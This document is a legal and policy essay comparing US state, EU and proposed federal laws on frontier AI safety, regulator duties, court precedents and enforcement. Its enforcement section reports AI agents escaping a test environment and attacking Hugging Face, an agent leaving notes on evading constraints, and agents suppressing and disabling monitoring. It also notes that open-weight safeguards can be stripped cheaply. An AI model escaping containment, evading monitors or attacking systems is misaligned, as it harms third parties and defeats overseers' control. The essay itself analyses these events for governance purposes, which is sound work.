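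California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, starting when they discover it. Illinois gives them 72 hours, starting when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and New York has a similar rule. Under such a rule, a developer can't gain time by putting off the meeting where it would reach that conclusion. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

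New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a statement giving their owners, addresses and contacts, so officials will know whom to call. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size.

All three states also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California and Illinois protect employees working on these risks who warn the authorities about them. The amended RAISE Act contains no such protection.

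The European Commission's text of *Article 53* mainly requires providers to document their models and share information about them. A provider must document how it trained and tested its model, and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

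Duties to achieve a particular result are much rarer. New York's original bill would have imposed one by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended Act omits this ban.

Among the laws now in force, Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to achieve a result. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also mitigate the systemic risks and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A company with a badly protected model would be in breach even if its written plan were excellent. But Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough, and companies and officials could disagree for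 years about what "adequate" means.

The EU's Code of Practice is supposed to make this more definite. Its safety chapter, from July 2025, singles out four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the Code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But they write the criteria themselves, within the Code's limits, so their duty is again partly to follow their own plan rather than to reach a result. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has every duty in Article 55, and must show the Commission that it is meeting them in some other adequate way.

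California's and New York's legislatures both wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which is as close as either law comes to stating the shared duty. But the sentence appears in each law's opening statement of intent, and none of the provisions that follow requires a developer to take due care.

### How to comply and still fail

In a hypothetical case, a large developer's framework promises a one-day test of whether its model can help with biological weapons. The framework says executives will meet to discuss what to do if the model answers more than 95 per cent of the questions correctly. The model scores 90 per cent, and the company publishes the result and releases the model. Terrorists then use the model to help them kill 200 people, and the company reports the attack the next morning.

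This company has written a plan, followed it, told the truth about it and reported on time. If its framework also covered the other required subjects, it may not have broken any of the three state laws, and an honest auditor in Illinois would have to confirm that it had complied. It could still lose a negligence suit, because all three laws leave other legal duties in place.

Suppose a more careful rival promises weekly tests by outside experts and misses one. California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million because the rival failed to follow its own framework. The law doesn't punish a company for making a weak promise, so a cautious lawyer might advise the rival to promise less next year. The rival would then have to publish its reasons, which might embarrass it. But the Future of Life Institute found that four leading companies had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause,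 which suggests that embarrassment is a limited deterrent.

Plan duties are still a reasonable way to begin while everyone is learning. Developers know more than legislators about which tests work, and a test fixed by statute could be out of date before the model it was written for was finished. Published plans also let outsiders compare companies and copy the best ideas. But plan duties leave each company to decide how much safety is enough, a question that assigning the duty was partly meant to settle.

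Even five good plans might fail to prevent a disaster. Suppose a terrorist gets half the steps for growing a virus from one company's model and the other half from a rival's. Each model passes its developer's test because neither gives all the steps. The state laws require each developer to plan for its own models, but they don't require anyone to test what several companies' models can do together.

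### A capable model below the line

Suppose a company finds a more efficient way to train and uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the state laws' threshold, to build a model that matches the best in the world. If this is its only model, the company has no duties under any of the three state laws, however dangerous the model is. If it also makes a larger model that exceeds the threshold, it must write a framework, but the framework only has to cover the larger model.

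In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may call for more legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether companies could tell before training that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could check. A definition based on capability tests does badly on the first point, because a company gets the results only after it has built the model.

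The EU handles the case better in principle. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and crossing a computing threshold only creates a presumption that it does. The efficient model therefore qualifies once it matches the most advanced models. But for now, a company must notify the Commission only if its model meets a computing threshold. The efficient model's developer could have all the duties in Article 55 without having to tell anyone, and the Commission would need to find out about the model some other way.

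A fixed threshold also works less well over time. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for an ability every year. An ability that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 8 × 10²⁵ next year, below the state laws' threshold, and would fall to the EU's after four years. Meanwhile, companies with more chips keep training unremarkable models that exceed the thresholds. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

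An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order is unfortunate, because raising the threshold would remove unremarkable models from the law without covering efficient models that fall below it. It would be better to set a low threshold that only requires companies to test their models, and to assign the heavier duties based on the results. Testing would cost small developers some money, but much less than the full set of duties.

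### An open-weight model that someone else alters

In the other hard case, a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes its weights, the numbers needed to run or change it. A second company downloads the model and trains it with another 10²⁴ operations so that it no longer refuses to help with weapons. The company then releases the altered version.

The second company probably has no duties under the state laws. The altered model may well count as a frontier model, since training it took more than 10²⁶ operations in total. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model, and the second company used half a per cent as much as the original developer. Illinois words its definition a little differently, so a court there might have more room to decide that the second company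 does have duties.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Here a third is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or 67 times what the second company used. If the second company didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the cutoff would instead be a third of the EU's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still more than the company used.

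The Commission chose a relative test on the grounds that changing a large model takes more computing power than making the same change to a small one. This is true of teaching a model a large new body of knowledge, but removing its safeguards can take very little computing power. So can making it dangerous by accident, as when a version of GPT-4o gave malicious responses after training on insecure code. The one-third rule also lets others alter a model more without becoming responsible for the result when its original developer used more computing power, even though such a model is likely to be more capable.

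However, the one-third figure is only an indication. The underlying question is whether the change has significantly altered the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that deliberately strips out safeguards has surely altered the risk, so the European Commission could treat it as a provider, with all the duties in Article 55. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and according to the guidelines, few modifications may currently meet the one-third test.

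The Commission explains that a company which makes a very large modification to a model should take on the duties because the original provider could not reasonably foresee the new risks. This seems to imply that the original provider should foresee what smaller changes can do. The provider would need to find out how easily someone could remove the safeguards before it publishes the weights, since it can't recall the model afterwards.

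The state laws are less clear about this. Publishing the weights counts as releasing the model, so the developer must publish its transparency report and follow its framework. But no state law expressly requires the framework to address what others might do to the model later. If New York's attorney general sued the developer, the developer could argue that the second company was responsible for the harm. The RAISE Act expressly preserves that argument, even though the second company probably had no duty under the Act to test anything.

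## What do regulators owe, and who can hold them to it?

The RAISE Act gives New York's attorney general the power to sue the developer in that last case, but no duty to sue anyone. Suppose a fire inspector has a duty to inspect every school once a year. If a school burns down after three years without an inspection, parents can point to the missed inspections. But if the inspector only has the power to close unsafe restaurants, and one burns down, the inspector can answer that there were other restaurants to visit.

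The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished duties from powers in 1913 by their effects on other people. If an official has a duty, somebody has a claim that the official perform it. An official with a power can change somebody's legal position, but nobody need have a claim to anything.

AI laws mostly require officials to review information and let them decide whether to intervene. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review reports from the public. If a developer breaks the law, the attorney general may sue for penalties, and nobody else can.

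### What the FRONTIER Act requires and permits

The most detailed federal proposal is a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues. In a statement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), one of the four, Erin Houchin, pointed to that week's news of an AI system breaking out of its developer's test environment. The bill went to two House committees the same day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

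The bill sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A *large frontier developer* has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and register.
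- A *very large frontier developer* has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the same period. It must also hire an independent verifier, a private body with a government licence, to judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

A rule that counts spending can set its revenue test much lower than the states do. A start-up that spends most of $3 billion on training would become a large developer once it had earned $50 million over three years, but it would not count as one while it sold nothing.

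The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with $100 billion of expected benefits could pass despite a 1 per cent chance of a $5 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $50 billion. This at least improves on the state laws, which have no standard applied by anyone other than the developer. But the people who benefit may not be the people who would suffer the disaster.

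The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would do most of the routine work, and gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop a model.

| Who | Action | May or must? |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary | Issue three sets of regulations within 180 days | Must |
| Under Secretary | Set up a channel for incident reports within 180 days, and review the reports that developers send | Must |
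| Under Secretary | Review reports from the public | May |
| Under Secretary | Revoke a verifier's licence after finding, for example, that it has lost its independence | Must |
| Under Secretary | Order an extra assessment of a very large developer | May |
| Under Secretary | Review the thresholds for the tiers every two years | Must |
| Under Secretary | Raise those thresholds (the bill gives no power to lower them) | May |
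| Verifier | Report on a very large developer at least every six months | Must |
| Verifier | Refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours | Must |
| Secretary | Suspend or restrict a model, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days | May |
| Secretary | Answer a developer's request to lift an order within 14 days | Must |
| Secretary | Lift an order once the danger has passed | Must |
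| Attorney General | Sue a developer that breaks the rules or defies an order | May |

The three sets of regulations cover the minimum contents of a safety framework, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the sponsors' guide to the bill, describes this rulemaking authority as "narrow", but the first set is important because it could stop a company from adopting a safety framework that promises only a one-day test.

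Suppose a verifier concludes on Monday morning that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, that its safeguards are failing, and that the danger is imminent. The verifier must tell the Secretary by Thursday morning, "for consideration of an emergency order". But nothing in the bill requires the Secretary to issue an order, reply, or reach a decision by any date.

No other federal official, including the President, could step in either, because the bill makes these orders the only federal way to restrict a model for presenting an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule protects companies from improvised bans, but it removes the backup that Schroeder thought a group's plan should include. Congress might not notice the failure, because the Secretary must tell it about every order but not about referrals that led to no order. State attorneys general who have signed up to receive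 referrals might learn of it, though the bill doesn't let them enforce or issue emergency orders.

If the Secretary does act, most of the deadlines that follow protect the developer. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then rule within 30 days and show that adequate evidence supports the order. The first order lapses after 45 days at the latest, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while the first is in force. If the developer applies on day 10 and the ruling comes on day 40, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that window, the same use of the model can't be restricted again unless the facts change, because the Secretary can't issue another first order on the same facts.

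Delay by the Under Secretary could also postpone the developers' duties. Very large developers don't have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the government licenses the first verifier that can take clients. If the licensing rules are a year late, the assessments will probably be a year late too, and no developer will have broken the law by waiting.

A less urgent warning may also change nothing. If the verifier finds the safeguards inadequate but sees no imminent danger, the developer must describe within 14 days what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier must give an opinion on that response within another seven days. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations, although the Under Secretary's regulations might.

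It makes sense to leave the Secretary some discretion, because if every referral automatically stopped a model, a private verifier could shut down part of one of the world's largest companies by mistake. A better rule would require the Secretary to answer each referral within, say, seven days and give written reasons, but leave the Secretary free to refuse. The bill already gives developers something very similar when they ask the Secretary to lift an order, and warnings about mass death seem to deserve at least as much.

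### The Senate draft and its rivals

Senators have discussed a broader "duty of care" for developers, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Under the proposal, the government could block the release of certain models, and the federal courts would have a role when it did. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were also debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

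This would require more of developers than the FRONTIER Act does, because a company could follow its own plan and still fall short of reasonable care. It would not obviously require more of the government, since blocking a release and requesting proof are powers rather than duties. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, did want more from officials. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports her saying that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. The senators had not published the wording that would determine whether those experts had to test every model or only the ones they chose.

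On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill as early as the following week. By 29 September, the bipartisan talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress.

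In September John Kennedy was about to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). After the attack on Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted the bill to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

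Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went furthest towards giving the government a task of its own. In the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she argues that federal agencies, including the national laboratories, must lead the testing of frontier models. In October she published a framework for catastrophic risks. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such lawsuits would make the public less dependent on regulators, but only after someone had been hurt.

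The White House has already given federal agencies some specific tasks. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) lists duties from an executive order. The government's personnel office had until 1 August to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists, and several agencies had to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, in which AI companies take part voluntarily. Agencies owe these duties to the President, who can cancel them, and executive orders normally include a clause denying anyone else a right to enforce them in court.

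### What the European Commission may do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules or ignores such a request.

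The AI Act's version of the verifier's referral is the "qualified alert", which a scientific panel of independent experts may send to the Commission when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate. Both steps are optional, whereas the FRONTIER Act at least requires the verifier to make a referral. Under the AI Act, businesses that build on a model have a right to complain to the Commission about its provider, but members of the public have no similar right against the makers of general-purpose models.

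### Suing an idle regulator in the United States

An American who thinks a federal agency is neglecting its job can sometimes sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. Three Supreme Court cases show when such a suit can succeed.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, because it had never approved them as safe and effective for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh its budget, its chances of success and its other priorities, and that it does not coerce anyone by refusing to act. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency guidelines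 for when to enforce. The Court left open whether judges could review a policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its responsibilities.

A Secretary who ignored the warning about the nerve agent would probably win a lawsuit under *Chaney*, because the FRONTIER Act specifies what the Secretary must find before issuing an order but not when the Secretary must issue one. A plaintiff would have a better chance by showing a settled policy of ignoring every referral, but by the time the policy was evident, several dangerous models might be in use.

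The statute in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) did use mandatory language. It required the Bureau of Land Management to manage certain lands so as not to spoil their suitability as wilderness. Campaigners sued because the Bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage the land, and they lost. The Court held that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, and this duty left the Bureau too much choice about how to meet it. This is close to the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A duty to "protect the public from catastrophic AI risk" would fail the same test, however firmly Congress worded it.

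The Court's example of a duty that judges can enforce was a law that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to issue certain regulations. A court could have ordered the Commission to issue them but could not have dictated their contents. The Under Secretary's three 180-day deadlines have the same form, so they are probably the most enforceable duties that the FRONTIER Act would give the government. A court could enforce the deadlines for writing these safety rules but could not require the rules to be good. A seven-day duty to decide on referrals would also pass the test, since a court could order the Secretary to decide without dictating the decision.

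*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) gives plaintiffs more hope of challenging the contents of a regulator's decision. Campaigners had petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, arguing that it lacked the authority and that regulation would be unwise anyway, partly because it might weaken the President's position in negotiations with developing countries. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the agency had the authority and had to base any refusal on the statute. The statutory test was whether the gases endangered public health or welfare, so the agency could not refuse on diplomatic grounds.

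A refusal to make a rule is therefore easier to challenge than a refusal to enforce one, although judges still defer heavily to the agency. Suppose someone petitions the Under Secretary to require a better test for biological weapons, and the Under Secretary refuses because stricter rules might help China overtake American companies. *Massachusetts* would give the petitioner a decent argument, because the relevant part of the FRONTIER Act concerns catastrophic risk. But a model's benefits also count under the bill's main safety standard, and the Under Secretary could argue that competitiveness is one of them.

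The process was discouragingly slow. The Environmental Protection Agency did not formally find that greenhouse gases were dangerous until December 2009, ten years after the petition. An AI developer might release dozens of models in that time. In 2025 the agency proposed to withdraw the finding.

Plaintiffs must also show that the agency's failure injures them in particular. Massachusetts could point to the coastline it was losing to the sea. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe has not lost anything yet, and a court may well call the fear speculative. The best plaintiff might be an organisation that wants to become a verifier but can't apply because the licensing rules are late. Its injury would be lost business, and if it won, the public would also benefit from the rules being issued.

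Changing "may" to "must" would not fully solve the problem. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states argued that immigration law required the government to arrest more people, and the relevant statutes contained the word "shall". The Court held that the states had no standing to sue, but noted that the analysis might differ if Congress specifically authorised such suits. A legislature that wants an enforceable duty to act should therefore specify who may sue when the regulator fails, which is one of the four things that a vague duty to prevent catastrophe leaves out.

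### How European courts gave one state its share

EU law allows lawsuits against EU institutions that fail to act. The plaintiff must first call on the institution to act, and may sue if it has not defined its position within two months. Governments and other EU institutions can use this procedure freely, but a private person can use it only if the institution owed them a decision. A citizen would therefore find it much harder than the European Parliament to sue the Commission for not investigating a model.

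The Parliament partly won a case of this sort in 1985. It had sued the Council, which represents national governments, for failing to create a common transport policy. The Court of Justice held that "a common transport policy" was too indefinite to determine which measures were missing. But it found that the Council had breached a separate treaty duty to free up cross-border transport services by a deadline. American judges drew much the same distinction in the wilderness case. The AI Act mostly provides that the Commission "may" act, so even the Parliament might have little to sue over.

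Human rights law has produced bolder results. In 2013 the Urgenda Foundation and 886 citizens sued the Netherlands over climate change. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld their victory in 2019, ordering the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The reasoning went from a duty shared by the whole world to a figure for one country:

1. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect people's lives and homes from real and immediate risks, and dangerous climate change is such a risk.
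2. No state can stop it alone, but each must do its part, and a state can't excuse itself by pointing out that its share of emissions is tiny.
3. Scientists and governments broadly agreed that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020.
4. The Netherlands had not shown why it could responsibly do less than the minimum.
5. The government could choose how to make the cut.

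Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below the 1990 level, helped by a mild winter and the pandemic.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women won a similar case at the European Court of Human Rights. The Court found that Switzerland had missed its past targets and had never worked out a limit on its total emissions. It required states to adopt a timetable and intermediate targets, keep them up to date, and show that they were meeting them, but it did not set an emissions limit itself. To hold Switzerland responsible, the Court needed to find only that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that they would have prevented it. Two months later, the Swiss parliament declared that the country had already done enough.

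The first two steps in *Urgenda* carry over to AI fairly well. A government can't excuse itself from acting on a grave danger by pointing out that other countries also contribute to it. The argument fails at the third step because AI risk has no unit comparable to a tonne of emissions. No scientific body has calculated how much safety testing the Netherlands or Switzerland owes, and governments have not agreed on a range. Each country's emissions cuts also add to the total reduction, whereas some AI safeguards are useless unless every company installs them. Finally, judges would have to predict an AI catastrophe from evidence that experts dispute, while courts in climate cases could see that heatwaves were killing older people.

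The procedural approach in *KlimaSeniorinnen* is more promising. A court could ask whether a state has a plan for finding out which models endanger its people, whether anyone is responsible for carrying it out, and whether the plan has a timetable. The court would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

An older Strasbourg case may be a better precedent than either. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, burying nearby homes and killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier, and nobody had acted. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life, because states must regulate dangerous activities and respond to known risks. A government that ignored a specific warning about a specific model would be in much the same position as the Istanbul authorities. The argument is much weaker for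 risks that nobody has identified.

Even with a strong claim, it would be hard to find the right body to sue. The AI Act gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but nobody can sue the Commission in Strasbourg because the EU has not joined the Convention. A member state would reply that enforcement is now the Commission's job. The Strasbourg court has held that states can't escape their human rights duties just by transferring powers, but it usually presumes that the EU protects those rights well enough.

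American plaintiffs can't easily copy the European cases. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process generally doesn't oblige the government to protect people from private violence. In the United States, a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to come from a statute.

### Staff and expertise

A court can order an agency to issue regulations by a certain date, but the agency still needs people to write them. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorises no budget or special hiring, and lets the office charge fees only to cover the cost of registering developers. An earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above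 its normal salary scale. The post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

That is one commentator's forecast, and Congress can still amend the bill, but the timetable supports it. Within 180 days, the Secretary must choose an Under Secretary, who must find staff, draft three sets of regulations, publish them for comment, read the comments and issue final versions. If the comment period lasts 60 days, everything else has to fit into four months. Unlike the other Under Secretaries of Commerce, this one would be appointed without a Senate vote, so senators would lose one chance to ask whether the candidate understands AI.

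A separate bill could supply some of what is missing. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee approved a measure to put the government's existing AI standards centre into law and authorise funding for it. A draft published by the House Science Committee (2026) requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish the centre within 60 days. But the FRONTIER Act does not mention this centre, so Congress could end up giving the duties to one office while the experts work in another.

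Even a well-funded regulator would depend on the companies it regulates. It would learn about most incidents from developers' own reports, and about most safety problems from verifiers that developers choose and pay. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this by making verifiers prove their independence from the AI industry before they get a licence, and by requiring Congress's auditors to report on that independence every year. Those checks would cost little and seem worth having, but they don't help when the verifier never sees the evidence.

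Employees could fill that gap, because they may notice a problem long before it appears in a report. The bill would let any member of the public, including a developer's own engineers, send the Under Secretary a confidential report of a critical safety incident. But it omits the whistleblower protections in the earlier draft, as another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes. An engineer who told the regulator what her employer had left out could lose her job, and the bill would require the Under Secretary to read the employer's report but not hers.

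## Can the assigned duties be enforced?

Even a well-staffed regulator can enforce a duty only if someone detects a company's breach, proves it, and ensures that the company loses more than it gained. If any of these steps fails, the duty becomes close to optional.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested all three. California later said in court that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a shared message board and that roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days.

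### Detecting a breach

OpenAI learned from the victim that it had lost control. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about warnings that the company should have heeded. Citing press reports, they described an agent that had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and earlier tests that ran with monitoring systems disconnected. Employees sometimes struggled to keep up with data from several simultaneous tests.

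METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). Such monitors can fail. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

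More incidents came to light once people started looking. OpenAI has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company deserves credit for counting, but it did so after a scandal, and people would have known little about these incidents otherwise.

Hugging Face noticed the attack because agents were breaking into its computers. Most breaches of the new safety laws would have no victim to notice them. If a developer promises to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons and then skips the test, nobody outside the company sees anything unusual. Only an employee, an auditor or a regulator with access to the company's records could discover the breach, so California's protection for employees who warn the authorities is more useful than it may look.

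### Why SB 53 probably required no report

The text of SB 53 mostly supports KQED's conclusion that OpenAI didn't have to report the July attack. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack clearly falls outside three of them.

| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
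| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Far less than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

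The exception in the last row probably doesn't protect OpenAI, because OpenAI's test measured hacking, not deception. But California would still have to show that the models used deception, and exploiting a flaw in a software service is closer to breaking in than to deceiving someone. An agent that suppressed an alert would be a clearer case of deception.

California would have a better argument that the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the law defines catastrophic risk to include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But OpenAI probably had no duty to report, mainly because nobody was hurt.

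That is a poor reason for officials not to hear about an event like this. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they can learn as much from a near collision as from an actual one. California could do the same by dropping the condition of death or injury for cases where a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers. The state might then receive many reports of trivial intrusions, but reading them would take far less work than investigating an incident it had never heard about.

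### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges deception and public nuisance.

In the deception claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for. A claim like this is easier to prove than a claim that the testing was too dangerous, because a court can compare the company's statements with its records without deciding how safe a sandbox should be. But a developer could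 protect itself by promising less, as it could with SB 53's planning duties.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. Public nuisance suits catastrophic risk better than most legal claims, because a court can order a company to end a nuisance before the worst happens.

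A public nuisance claim is also harder to win. OpenAI can argue that its agents attacked particular companies and agencies rather than interfering with a right that everyone shares. American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making paint manufacturers pay to remove lead paint from older homes, and the manufacturers settled in 2019 for $305 million. Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to treat the marketing of opioid painkillers as a public nuisance.

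The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its Civil Code, but not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful" business practice, including breaches of other statutes. SB 53 forbids large developers to depart from their published frameworks or to mislead the public about following them. A watchdog had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which the company disputed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

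Bonta had a practical reason to lead with the older laws, which offer stronger remedies than SB 53's fines. The state wants an injunction, which would make OpenAI change how it tests its models, and abatement, which would make it remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices and to pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

The size of that last penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation:

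- If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, two defendants would owe $400,000.
- If each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the July attack is one, they would owe $88 million.
- If the company misled a million customers, and each is one, they would owe $5 billion.

California judges have accepted large counts of violations before. In 2022 an appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, calculated at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

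OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Those steps should count in OpenAI's favour when a judge decides what else to order. The complaint about being singled out is weaker. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta compared AI with a car or a toy. A car maker couldn't defend bad brakes by showing that its rivals' brakes were bad too. *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 negligence case, concerned tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the judge held the owners liable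 because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

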